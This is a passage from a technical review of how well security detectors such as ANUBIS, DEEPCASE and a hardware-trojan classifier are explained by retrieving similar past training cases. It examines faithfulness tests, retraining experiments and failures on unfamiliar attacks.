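| Representer points | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
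| Influence functions | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Representer points combine the dot product of last-layer activations with a weight for each training example. They always revealed the planted mark but found the right subclass less than a third of the time. Influence functions, which the researchers computed only for the final layer, were almost perfect at finding wrong labels but never revealed the mark. A method's success on one of these tests is evidently a poor predictor of its success on another.

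The results were weaker on photographs, where an approximate version of gradient similarity revealed the mark half the time. The network mostly ignored the mark in photographs, which left only 72 test images.

Anjum and colleagues could plant a shortcut in ANUBIS by inserting a pause of exactly seven seconds into a third of the training attacks. After training, they would insert the same pause into harmless traces and keep those that the network flags only with the pause, so the pause must have caused these false alarms. If nearly all the matched examples contained the pause, the matches would reflect what the network had learned. If only a third did, the matches would be no more informative than training attacks picked at random, and an analyst might spend an hour looking for a pattern in the programs.

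### Whether another training run gives the same match

A match can also depend on arbitrary details of how the network was trained. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) reports that influence functions, the cosine similarity of gradients and several related methods are extremely sensitive to a network's starting weights, the order of the training data and the batch size. The paper proposes judging such methods by whether they can detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

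*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports a similar problem among networks drawn from a distribution, a setup closer to that of ANUBIS. The researchers mislabeled 10% of the training examples and drew 50 versions of the trained network. The share of wrong labels that a method found varied widely between versions. The researchers suggest averaging the scores over the versions.

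The abstracts and results of the two papers don't show how stable the distances in ANUBIS are, but the developers could test this by training it ten times and comparing the matches. Suppose all ten networks detect attacks equally well but between them match the same alert to seven different attacks. Each match might accurately reflect its own network, but the researchers could not use any one match as evidence of a pattern that ANUBIS consistently learns from these data.

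### What the match is supposed to show

Someone has to decide what a match is meant to show before testing whether it is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper examined explanations that score or select parts of the input. One criterion, comprehensiveness, measures how far the network's score falls when the selected part is removed. Another, sufficiency, checks whether the score stays high when only the selected part is kept.

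Here is an invented case in which a network gives a trace a score of 0.90. One explanation selects the shell command and the other selects the timing:

| Selected part | Score without it | Score with only that part |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Timing | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Removing the shell command lowers the score by 0.40, while removing the timing lowers it by only 0.10, so the shell command ranks higher on comprehensiveness. The timing ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces a higher score by itself. Both measurements are correct, and they could differ in this way if the shell command mattered only in combination with a network connection.

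Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criterion must depend on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose that a short credit history and a high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A method that splits the 4 points equally would give the first two factors 2 each and leave them out of a notice that lists only two reasons. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, so the notice would omit the changes that would help the applicant most.

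When a system explains an alert by retrieving a training attack, it doesn't state what the match shows about the network. The match could mean that the network represents the two traces in similar ways, that the earlier attack taught the network to flag this one, or that the network flagged both because of something they share. The formula in ANUBIS directly supports only the claim about similar representations, but Anjum and colleagues rely on the claim about a shared cause when they write that ANUBIS "understands" the common structure of their two traces.

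### Changing the pattern and changing the details

In the displayed match, the supposed pattern is a command interpreter that receives injected code, followed by a browser that visits a malicious site. If the network relies on this pattern, its prediction should change when the pattern is gone and stay roughly the same when only the details change. The researchers could test both with altered versions of the flagged trace. These invented scores show how two networks might respond:

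| Version of the trace | Network that learned the pattern | Network that relies on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Different shell, browser and timing | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| No visit to the site, same timing | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Anjum and colleagues present only the original trace, which isn't enough to tell the two networks apart. Swapping PowerShell for cmd.exe without changing the timing wouldn't be enough either. To distinguish them, the researchers have to vary the details that an alternative explanation depends on.

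They also have to allow for the random weights. The flagged trace's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.024, so an average over ten of them would typically be off by about 0.008. A fall from 0.91 to 0.90 could be due to chance. Using the same draws of the weights for every version would remove most of this noise.

Editing the numbers could produce an impossible trace, because removing one event also changes the event counts and waiting times for later events. It would be safer to repeat the attack on a test machine with one step changed and record the new log. The researchers should also test harmless activity that looks like the pattern, such as an administrator's script that runs PowerShell and then opens the company's own website. If the network flags this too, it has probably learned something broader, such as "a shell followed by a browser".

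The introduction to the ANUBIS paper suggests an even simpler experiment. Anjum and colleagues contrast Word starting cmd.exe with the harmless reverse, but they don't report what ANUBIS predicts for either. If ANUBIS gave both the same score, it could hardly have learned the order of events in this case.

### Comparing the match with random attacks

Anjum and colleagues found their pattern by studying two traces that they knew the software had matched. People are good at finding similarities between two attacks, so the researchers need to know how often they would find a pattern in an unmatched pair. They could give analysts 100 pairs matched by ANUBIS and 100 pairs made up of an alert and a randomly chosen training attack, without revealing which were which. If the analysts found a convincing pattern in 80 of the matched pairs and 75 of the random ones, such a pattern would be poor evidence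 that ANUBIS had found anything.

Pairs from an untrained copy of ANUBIS would make the comparison more informative. Suppose the analysts found patterns in 80 of 100 matches from the trained network, 78 of 100 from the untrained one and 30 of 100 random pairs. The matches would be good because of how the software converts traces into numbers, and training would have added almost nothing.

### Removing the matched examples and retraining

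To find out whether the matched attacks taught the network to flag an alert, the developers would have to retrain it without them. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a procedure they could use. The researchers chose 100 test inputs that the network classified correctly in all five training runs. For each input, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the network three times and checked whether it now misclassified the input on average. For comparison, they also tried removing random examples of the same class.

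Removing a single matched attack would probably change nothing, because its copies and other similar attacks would remain in the training data. In Su and colleagues' experiments with votes among neighbours, changing a prediction on one task took a median of 211 removals. The developers could therefore remove the 200 attacks closest to an alert, with all their copies, and compare the result with the result of removing 200 random attacks.

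If the alert's score fell from 0.91 to 0.40 when the network was trained without the closest attacks, but only to 0.88 without the random ones, the network would seem to have learned to flag the alert from attacks like the matched one. If both scores stayed near 0.9, the network might have learned the same pattern from the remaining attacks, or its prediction might depend on something that nearly all attacks have in common. The researchers could then remove every training attack that fits the pattern they described. If a network trained without those attacks still flagged the alert, it would have to be using something other than that pattern.

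Retraining takes a lot of computation. The toolkit's guide, *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, explains that retraining provides a well-defined correct answer but isn't feasible for large experiments. The ANUBIS model is small, though, taking up only about 6 megabytes of memory. Testing 100 alerts, with three training runs each for the closest and the random attacks, would take 600 runs. At an hour per run, that would be 25 days on one machine, or about a day on 25 machines.

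### Predicting what the network will do next

Another approach is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that an explanation is faithful if people who have read it get better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. An observer sees an input and the model's answer, and then predicts its answer to a slightly different input, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

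```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help observers, and a negative gain means it misled them.

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, using other language models as observers. The explanations improved the observers' predictions of the models, with gains between 11% and 37%. Most of the gain remained when an explanation was replaced with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For one family of models, it fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. A reasonable explanation can evidently help an observer predict a model even if another model wrote it. Despite the average gains, about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the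 model, led every observer to the wrong prediction.

For ANUBIS, the observers would be analysts, who would each see an alert and predict whether the network would also flag a similar trace. Some should see the alert alone, some with its matched example, and some with a randomly chosen attack, because any example might help by showing what attacks in these data look like. The results would suggest that the match conveys something about the network's decision on that alert only if analysts predicted more accurately with the match than with the random attack.

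Mayne and colleagues chose similar inputs from real data and allowed at most two features to differ, because invented changes can be unrealistic and very different inputs mostly test the observer's general knowledge. The ANUBIS researchers could likewise use recorded traces that differ from the alert in one or two events. About half should be traces that the network flags, since otherwise an analyst could do well by always giving the same answer.

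This experiment could also measure how much searching only the attack traces limits analysts' ability to predict the network's behavior. An analyst who sees that an alert resembles a PowerShell attack still has to guess whether the network would flag a routine software update that uses PowerShell. If some analysts also saw the closest harmless trace and their predictions improved, the developers would have a practical reason to search the other 4 million traces.

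## What have other security systems found when explaining by past cases?

The most direct measurements of this form of explanation come from research on computer chips. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) measured how closely the past cases shown to an engineer agree with the classifier's prediction. Other teams have used clusters of past alerts to label new ones, or retrieved similar incidents for analysts. They measured how much work this saves or whether experts find the cases relevant.

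### Malicious circuits in chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which detects a rare combination of inputs, and a payload, which might then send secret data to one of the chip's outputs. A software update can't remove it, so engineers look for it in the design file, which lists the chip's logic gates and their connections.

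Whitten and colleagues took 30 public test circuits with 56,959 gates in total, of which 358 (0.6%) belong to a trojan. They described each gate with five numbers. One is the number of inputs to the logic gates two levels upstream, included because a trigger that activates only on a rare event tends to need many inputs. The other four are distances, measured in levels of logic, to the nearest chip input, the nearest chip output, and the nearest flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) in each direction.

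Their main classifier, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, so it is not a neural network. The researchers trained it on a random 60% of the gates, used another 20% to choose the alert threshold, and tested it on the remaining 11,392. It flagged 104 of these, 50 of them malicious, and missed 22 other malicious gates.

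For each test gate, the software then finds the five training gates whose numbers are closest by straight-line distance. It shows their labels, the circuits they come from and their line numbers in the design files, so the engineer can inspect each earlier case.

### The correspondence score

Whitten and colleagues call the agreement between a prediction and its five neighbours "correspondence". Close neighbours count for more than distant ones:

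```
weight of a neighbour = 1 / (distance + 1)²

correspondence = total weight of neighbours with the predicted label
                 / total weight of all five neighbours
```

Their worked example is a gate that the classifier has flagged as malicious:

| Neighbour | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0 | 1.000 |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.250 |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.250 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0.111 |
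| Benign | 2 | 0.111 |

The malicious neighbours account for 1.611 of the total weight of 1.722, so the correspondence is 93.5%. The paper reports 94.2%, which doesn't follow from its formula. One passage defines correspondence as a plain count of neighbours, which would give 80%, but the paper describes its results as weighted by distance.

Whitten and colleagues suggest that an engineer treat a score near 100% as strong support for the prediction and review the gate by hand if the score is below 70%.

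### Interpreting the 96.51%

The average correspondence over all the test gates was 96.51%, which Whitten and colleagues interpret as close agreement between the precedents and the classifier. But almost every gate is benign, so almost any choice of neighbours would agree with almost any prediction. The paper gives no chance level for comparison. The two calculations below use the paper's counts but are not from the paper.

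Suppose the software picked five training gates at random and gave them equal weight. Of the 34,175 training gates, 33,961 (99.37%) are benign. The classifier called 11,288 of the 11,392 test gates (99.09%) benign. The average correspondence would be:

```
0.9909 × 0.9937 + 0.0091 × 0.0063 = 0.985
```

Random neighbours would therefore score about 98.5%, slightly more than the real ones. This is presumably because malicious training gates are matched to benign test gates more often than they would be in a random draw. Whatever the reason, the reported figure is no evidence that the precedents support the predictions.

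For malicious gates, the average was 75.28%. Assuming that this covers the 72 test gates that really are malicious, the classifier called 50 of them malicious and 22 benign. With random neighbours, the average would be:

```
(50/72) × 0.0063 + (22/72) × 0.9937 = 0.308
```

The real neighbours score well above this 31%, so gates from trojans tend to lie close to each other. This is the more informative result, but the 22 missed gates may inflate it. Correspondence measures agreement with the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right, so a missed trojan gate surrounded by benign gates scores close to 100%. If all 22 scored 100%, the 50 that the classifier caught would average about 64%, which is low enough for a manual review under the researchers' rule.

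The paper doesn't report whether the 54 false alarms had lower scores than the 50 real detections. If they did, the score could help engineers sort alerts. The researchers also didn't test the explanations on engineers.

### The same precedents for every classifier

The search for neighbours uses only the five input numbers, so its results don't depend on the classifier. Whitten and colleagues also trained a random forest, which flagged 65 gates, and a support vector machine, which flagged 450. An engineer would see the same five precedents for a given gate with any of the three classifiers, so the precedents would necessarily fail the randomisation test.

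The neighbours do provide a check on the classifier. If it flags a gate but all five neighbours are benign, it has either detected something that a simple comparison misses or made a mistake. An engineer would benefit from knowing about this disagreement before spending a day on the gate.

The second opinion may depend on how the software handles ties. The five features are whole numbers, so many gates probably have the same values for all five. If 200 training gates matched the flagged one, the software would have to pick five of them, perhaps the first five in the file. The engineer might see five benign gates and never learn that 40 of the others were malicious. Whitten and colleagues don't say how their software chooses.

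### Circuits left out of training

Twenty-two of the 30 circuits are versions of one design, a serial port called RS232. With a random split of the gates, a test gate's nearest neighbour could be practically the same gate in another version. Whitten and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test with whole circuits left out of training, and then with whole families of circuits left out:

| What the test set contains | Precision | Recall |
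|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all gates | 48% | 69% |
| One serial-port circuit, with the other versions still in training | 79% | 82% |
| One of the eight larger circuits | 4% | 6% |
| A whole family of circuits | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The detector works on new versions of familiar circuits but fails almost completely on unfamiliar ones. Whitten and colleagues explain that the five numbers depend heavily on a circuit's overall size and layout, so values that are suspicious in one design may be ordinary in another.

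They measured only detection in these tests, not correspondence. The overall correspondence score might well have stayed high, since nearly all the gates and their neighbours would still have been benign. An engineer who relied on that score could then miss that the detector had stopped working.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, using 16 circuits from the same public collection and 36 features per gate. They report F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. XGBoost's F1 was 0.946 with a random split, 0.732 with one circuit left out and 0.464 with a whole family left out. The 0.464 is much better than Whitten and colleagues' result, perhaps because of the additional features, but the two teams also used different thresholds and averaging methods.

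Xiao and colleagues also counted how many gates shared a name with a gate in a related circuit. In the circuit families with several versions, 46,626 of the 46,628 benign gates did. A shared name doesn't guarantee identical surroundings, but it suggests that nearly every benign gate has a close copy elsewhere in the data. A precedent found under a random split may therefore be little more than another version of the same gate.

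### How DEEPCASE uses past cases

DEEPCASE, built by van Ede and colleagues, uses past cases to determine how to handle a new alert. It takes security events that detectors have already raised, such as "self-signed certificate", and evaluates each one based on the events that came before it.

1. For each new event, DEEPCASE collects up to ten earlier events from the same machine and the previous 24 hours. These are the event's context.
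2. A neural network reads the context in order and gives each earlier event an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then tries to predict the new event from the weighted context. The software already knows which event occurred, but the exercise trains the network to give high weights to the earlier events that help to predict it.
3. The software adds up the weights for each type of event. Two sequences are similar if these totals are similar, and the software groups similar sequences into clusters of at least five.
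4. An operator inspects a sample of perhaps ten sequences from each cluster and gives the whole cluster a risk level.
5. When a new sequence is close enough to a known cluster, it inherits the cluster's label. If no cluster is close enough, the sequence goes to an operator.

Van Ede and colleagues give an example with these ten earlier events:

| Earlier events | Total attention |
|---|---|
| Regular contact with an outside server, three times | 0.967 |
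| Login to a cryptocurrency mining pool, four times | 0.019 |
| Three other events | 0.014 |

The mining logins are the most frequent, but the network gives almost all its attention weight to the regular contact, which could come from malware waiting for instructions. DEEPCASE therefore groups this sequence with others in which such contact dominates. Without the weights, it would have put the sequence in a cluster that mixed regular contact with cryptocurrency activity.

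DEEPCASE compares two sequences by adding up the absolute differences between their totals. Suppose another sequence has totals of 0.94 for regular contact, 0.02 for mining and 0.04 for the rest. The differences are about 0.03, 0 and 0.03, which add up to about 0.06. This is below the limit of 0.1, so DEEPCASE treats the two sequences as similar.

If the network gives the actual event a probability below 0.2, DEEPCASE keeps the rest of the network fixed and adjusts the attention weights to make that event as probable as possible. This raised the share of events that reached 0.2 from 86% to 92%. The adjusted weights describe a context that fits the event, but they aren't the weights the network first produced. They still reflect how the sequence got its label, because DEEPCASE uses them to choose the cluster.

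In DEEPCASE, unlike in ANUBIS, the past cases determine the label, so an analyst who asks why DEEPCASE labelled an alert "high risk" can look at the cluster and see the cases the label came from.

### Workload and errors in DEEPCASE

Van Ede and colleagues tested DEEPCASE on 10.5 million events that detectors had raised at 20 organisations over five months. They used risk labels already in the data to simulate the operators. One organisation produced 68% of the events and 82% of those labelled as attacks, so the results mostly describe that organisation.

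In the first month, DEEPCASE sorted 94% of about 2 million sequences into 1,642 clusters. If operators inspected ten sequences from each cluster and every sequence that didn't fit into a cluster, they would look at about 127,000 sequences, or 6% of the total. Over the next four months, DEEPCASE labelled 86.7% of the sequences automatically. The researchers calculated that it reduced the overall workload by 90.5%, and that operators would still have had to inspect roughly 670,000 sequences.

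That count includes no work for automatically labelled sequences, although DEEPCASE is supposed to warn an operator when a sequence matches a malicious cluster. DEEPCASE labelled about 164,000 sequences as high risks or attacks. If operators read all of these too, the reduction would be about 88%.

DEEPCASE rarely gave a sequence too low a risk level. It did so 47 times among 6.1 million automatic labels. It gave too high a level about 520,000 times. The paper's counts show how reliable each label was:

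| Label from DEEPCASE | Sequences | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 4,896,718 | More than 99.9% |
| Low risk | 944,855 | 70% |
| Medium risk | 93,346 | 3% |
| High risk | 150,615 | 2% |
| Attack | 13,847 | 93% |

An operator could rely on the "attack" and "information only" labels, but about 49 of every 50 "high risk" labels were wrong. Most of those sequences were events that the organisation had recorded only for information. A likely cause is the rule that when the sample from a cluster contains more than one risk level, the operator gives the whole cluster the highest. About one cluster in seven was mixed in this way, but these clusters held a third of the clustered sequences in the first month.

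Sampling can also cause the opposite error. If a cluster of 1,000 sequences included ten attacks, a sample of ten sequences would contain an attack only about 10% of the time. The operator would usually label the cluster harmless, and DEEPCASE would then dismiss similar attacks. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that for the mixed clusters in their data, a sample of ten would include the highest risk level about 85% of the time. To reach 95%, an operator would have to inspect 95 sequences per cluster. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 47 underestimates come from labels based on samples or on whole clusters.

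Some of those 47 involved an event with no context. For example, the first sign of Bladabindi, a program that gives attackers remote control of a computer, appeared on a machine where detectors had recently reported nothing else. DEEPCASE classified this event as information only.

### Whether the attention network improves the matches

Van Ede and colleagues also ran the system without the attention network, which makes it possible to see what learning added to the comparison. One version looked for exact copies of past sequences, and another clustered them with equal weights for all the earlier events:

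| Method | Labelled automatically | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 75.7% | 94.0% |
| Clusters with equal weights | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Clusters with attention weights | 86.7% | 91.5% |

The attention network let DEEPCASE match more sequences to past cases but didn't make the labels much more accurate. Most sequences were exact copies of earlier ones. The researchers say the attention network roughly halves the workload, but their figure for the full system includes a second round of clustering, which the figure for equal weights appears to leave out. If we compare only the automatic labels, the share of sequences left unlabelled falls from 19.4% with equal weights to 13.3% with the attention network, a drop of about a third.

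Adding new cases also helped more than retraining the network. When the researchers updated DEEPCASE every month, the share of events it could handle rose from 87% to 93%. They found that the gain came from new clusters, and that the retrained network sometimes became less confident because it had more possible events to choose from.

### Retrieving similar incidents

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a commercial Microsoft product that shows an analyst up to five similar incidents (groups of related alerts) from the previous 180 days. The software adds up the features of the alerts in each incident, compresses tens of thousands of columns into 40 numbers that keep 95% of the variation, and uses these numbers to find similar incidents.

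The stored incidents include attacks, false positives and benign triggers, and the customer's own analysts graded each one. So an analyst might learn that the last five similar incidents were all harmless, which ANUBIS could not show.

A separate model, a random forest, predicts the new incident's grade. The compression doesn't use the grades, so the retrieved incidents, like the neighbours in the chip study, are probably little help in explaining the model's prediction. They may still be worth reading for an analyst. Microsoft's security experts judged 94% of them relevant, and the system retrieved at least one for 98% of incidents.

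These figures are encouraging, but an incident can be relevant without helping an analyst reach the right decision. Freitas and Gharib chose not to compare their design with alternatives, so we don't know whether a simple search for incidents with the same detectors would have done as well. Customers rated 89% of their interactions positively, but this figure also covers the predicted grades and the suggested responses. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), a later paper on a related Microsoft system, still cites the product as an industry-scale example of such assistance.

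Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, trained a neural network specifically to compare incidents. Their software builds graphs by linking alerts that share a username or network address within a short time. The network learns from pairs of graphs labelled as the same or different kinds of attack step, then compares each new graph with a store of known ones. It also produces weights that show which alerts in the two graphs resemble each other, so an analyst could see what the match is based on. If no stored graph is close enough, the software returns nothing, which may mean the activity is harmless or new.

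The researchers tested it on eight simulations of an attack on a small company. For two kinds of attack step, the network placed the right graphs much closer to the stored ones, on average, than unrelated graphs:

| Attack step | Average distance, same step | Average distance, unrelated | Closest unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a command with administrator rights | 0.03 | 1.46 | 0.00 |
| Switching to another user's account | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.07 |

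The paper prints these distances as negative numbers, and the table leaves out the minus signs. The averages look better than they should because a few unrelated graphs were extremely far away, at distances of up to 1,103. At least one unrelated graph was as close to a stored case as a real match. Each attack step also had only two test graphs, and the eight simulations repeat the same attack with slight variations. The experiment shows that the network can recognise a near-repeat, but it can't show how often an analyst would receive a misleading case.

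The software is also slow because it has to compare each new graph with every stored one, and the work for each comparison grows with the product of their sizes. Two graphs of 10,000 alerts each would require about 100 million comparisons between alerts. Website scans produced graphs of up to 13,300 alerts, and the process was so slow that the researchers tested only 100 unrelated graphs for these scans.

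A system that explains alerts by past cases needs a suitable case to retrieve. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, studied 596 alerts at a major internet company and found that more than half had not occurred before. The alerts came from a collection that favoured cases the company's existing tool had handled badly, so the share may be lower among ordinary alerts. A first occurrence can also resemble an older attack of a different kind, which may be why Microsoft's software found something similar for 98% of incidents, but the resemblance may be weak. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, warn that systems that depend on historical context can do worse when an attack is new or when harmless activity looks like an attack.

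## When is the nearest training example a poor guide?

A search for the nearest training example always finds one, however far away it is. If ANUBIS flagged an attack unlike anything in its training data, the software would still return the closest training attack. Anjum and colleagues don't mention showing the distance as well. Even if the software did, an analyst couldn't tell whether a distance of 0.6 was close or far without knowing how far apart known attacks usually are.

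### Measuring support from the training data

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a way to measure how well the training data support a prediction. It works with an ordinary trained network:

1. The software records the activation of every layer for every training example.
2. For a new input, it finds the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 per layer and compared them by cosine similarity.
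3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours that have a different label and adds up the counts for all the layers.
4. It does the same for a set of held-out examples, which have known labels but played no part in the training.
5. It compares the new input's count with the held-out ones:

```
support for a label = held-out examples with at least as many disagreeing neighbours
                      / all held-out examples
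```

The prediction is the label with the most support. Papernot and McDaniel call that label's support the "credibility" and also report a "confidence", which is 1 minus the support for the runner-up.

Here is an invented case with three layers and five neighbours at each:

| Layer | Attacks among the neighbours | Harmless traces among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 |
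| Third | 5 | 0 |

Four neighbours disagree with the label "attack" and 11 disagree with "harmless". Suppose ten held-out examples have 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 disagreeing neighbours. Two of them have four or more, so the credibility of "attack" is 20%. None has 11 or more, so the support for "harmless" is zero and the confidence is 100%. "Attack" is clearly the better of the two labels, but eight of the ten held-out examples had fewer neighbours that disagreed with their own label. The neighbours in this case also change between the early and late layers, which Papernot and McDaniel treat as a sign that the network may be making a mistake.

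They tested the method on networks that read handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks'. They then showed two of the networks images that didn't belong to the task:

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Network's own probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Digits | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
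| House numbers | Animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

For images with no precedent, credibility was much lower than the network's own probability, as it should be. But it also varied widely on ordinary photographs of house numbers, so a low value may mean that an input is unfamiliar or just that it is hard to read.

Another of their experiments shows that the neighbours of a wrong prediction can be convincing. A well-known image network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images, searching only the predicted class, as in ANUBIS. These showed basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the ten nearest images in that class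 showed tennis players dressed in white on a green background. Both sets of images resembled the photograph, although both predictions were wrong.

An attacker may also try to make an input look familiar. Papernot and McDaniel found that when images altered to fool the network led to a wrong prediction, credibility was usually low. An attacker who knew about the method could still change the method's answer for about 20% of digits and 70% of house numbers, although the altered images in the paper also look ambiguous to a person. Later researchers found stronger attacks on the method. High credibility gives some protection against accidental mismatches but much less against someone who deliberately imitates familiar activity.

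### A warning for distant matches

ANUBIS couldn't compute this kind of support from attack traces alone, because every neighbour would share the label "attack". It would also be fairer to compare a flagged trace with held-out attacks than with a random sample of held-out traces. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 images for the digits, but 750 random traces from the first day of the ANUBIS data would contain only about three attacks. The rest would be harmless, most of them probably with harmless neighbours, and almost any attack would look poorly supported beside them.

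A simpler check would need only the distances ANUBIS already computes. The developers could hold back 99 known attacks and measure how far each is from its nearest training attack. If only two of the 99 were as far from their nearest match as the alert is from its own, the report could warn the analyst that the alert has no close precedent.

Such a warning appears by mistake more often when there are fewer held-out attacks. Suppose the software warns whenever an alert is farther from its match than all N held-out attacks were. An attack of a familiar kind then triggers the warning with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 1% with 99 held-out attacks and 10% with nine. Moon and colleagues give the same formula for detectors that raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest one from a period of normal activity. When they used only a small sample of that period for one detector, its median number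 of false alarms rose from 2 to 464 on the same network and test data.

### Attacks without a precedent

Instead of measuring support, ANUBIS shows a match only if the network's repeated predictions agree, which can happen even with unfamiliar input. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Consistent predictions | Scattered predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain a similar attack | The analyst sees a useful match | The analyst sees no match, although a useful one exists |
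| The training data contain nothing similar | The analyst sees a distant match that looks like any other | The analyst sees no match and isn't told that there is no precedent |

The rule withheld a match from 448 malicious predictions in the ANUBIS tests. These probably include many of the unfamiliar traces that an analyst would most want explained.

The rule didn't catch all the mistakes either. Anjum and colleagues list 94 incorrect predictions for the second day but only 58 uncertain ones, so at least 36 of the mistakes were consistent predictions. They don't say whether these were missed attacks or false alarms. A false alarm would have reached the analyst with a matched attack.

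Unfamiliar activity is also more common in practice than in the usual test data. For *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected logs from customers of two commercial security services and measured what share of each process's log entries were new compared with earlier logs. In the 2018 DARPA recordings that researchers often use, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% new entries. On a real computer, only about 65% did, and about 20% of processes had only new entries.

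Recent evidence supports matching by precedent. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly warned that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If most attackers reuse known weaknesses, a good collection of past attacks should contain something similar to most new ones.

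However, an attack familiar to the NCSC may be missing from a detector's training data. Anjum and colleagues trained ANUBIS on three days of staged attacks, which cover a small part of what attackers are known to do.

A familiar attack may also look unfamiliar to the network if an AI system carries it out. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster, and much of the input to ANUBIS concerns timing. Suppose a process normally runs one shell command a minute. The ANUBIS formula for waiting times gives 0.28 if a person types the next command after 20 seconds, and 0.008 if an AI agent issues the same command after half a second. An analyst would recognise the command in both cases, but the network might not match the two traces, though nobody appears to have tested this on ANUBIS.

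New kinds of attack may also become more common. On 1 December the agency published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that it did so because two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaws. Attackers with such models could find ways into a network that are unlike any in existing data. Their later steps, such as looking up user names and copying passwords, might still resemble past attacks, so a detector might find a good match for those steps but none for the way in.

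### Near-copies from the same intrusion

A random division of the ANUBIS data could put parts of one intrusion in both the training and test sets, which would make matching look easier than it is in practice. Here are two invented traces that overlap in this way:

```
training data:   winword.exe → cmd.exe → update.exe
test data:       winword.exe → cmd.exe → tool.exe
```

The traces share their first two events, so ANUBIS would probably find an almost perfect match.

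Anjum and colleagues probably had many such overlaps in their data. The 57,474 attack traces they drew over the three days would contain about 684,000 events at the average lengths they list, but they had earlier counted only 292,367 attack events in the whole dataset. Unless more than half of the events in the attack traces were harmless, some attack events must appear in more than one trace.

If a random split puts 80% of the traces in the training set and a test trace overlaps with one other trace, there is an 80% chance that the other trace is in the training set. If the test trace overlaps with three others, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

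Real attacks produce many near-copies too. Xiao and colleagues tested a detector called NodLink on a cloud server that attackers were using to mine cryptocurrency. The 27,329 items it correctly flagged in the provenance graph came from only 112 distinct entities (an average of 244 items each), such as programs that had run many times.

Near-copies would also distort a count of supporting neighbours. If a program has run 244 times, all 75 of an alert's neighbours at a layer could be runs of that one program. ANUBIS adds more copies by repeating attack traces during training. An analyst would learn more from being told that the neighbours come from four separate intrusions than that there are 75 of them.

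The developers could run a fairer test by training ANUBIS on the first day and testing it on the second. Both days include remote code execution followed by movement between machines, so there should be a useful match, but it would have to come from a different day's attack. The test would still be easy because the same team of hired attackers worked on both days. Splitting the data from a single machine would be less useful. Guerra and colleagues left OpTC out of their main comparison partly because each machine that researchers usually select from it has only one attack scenario, so a split would either put parts of the same campaign on both sides or leave one side without attacks.

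The results could change a lot, as they did for the hardware trojan detector when Whitten's team left out whole families of circuits.

### What the 2026 audits found

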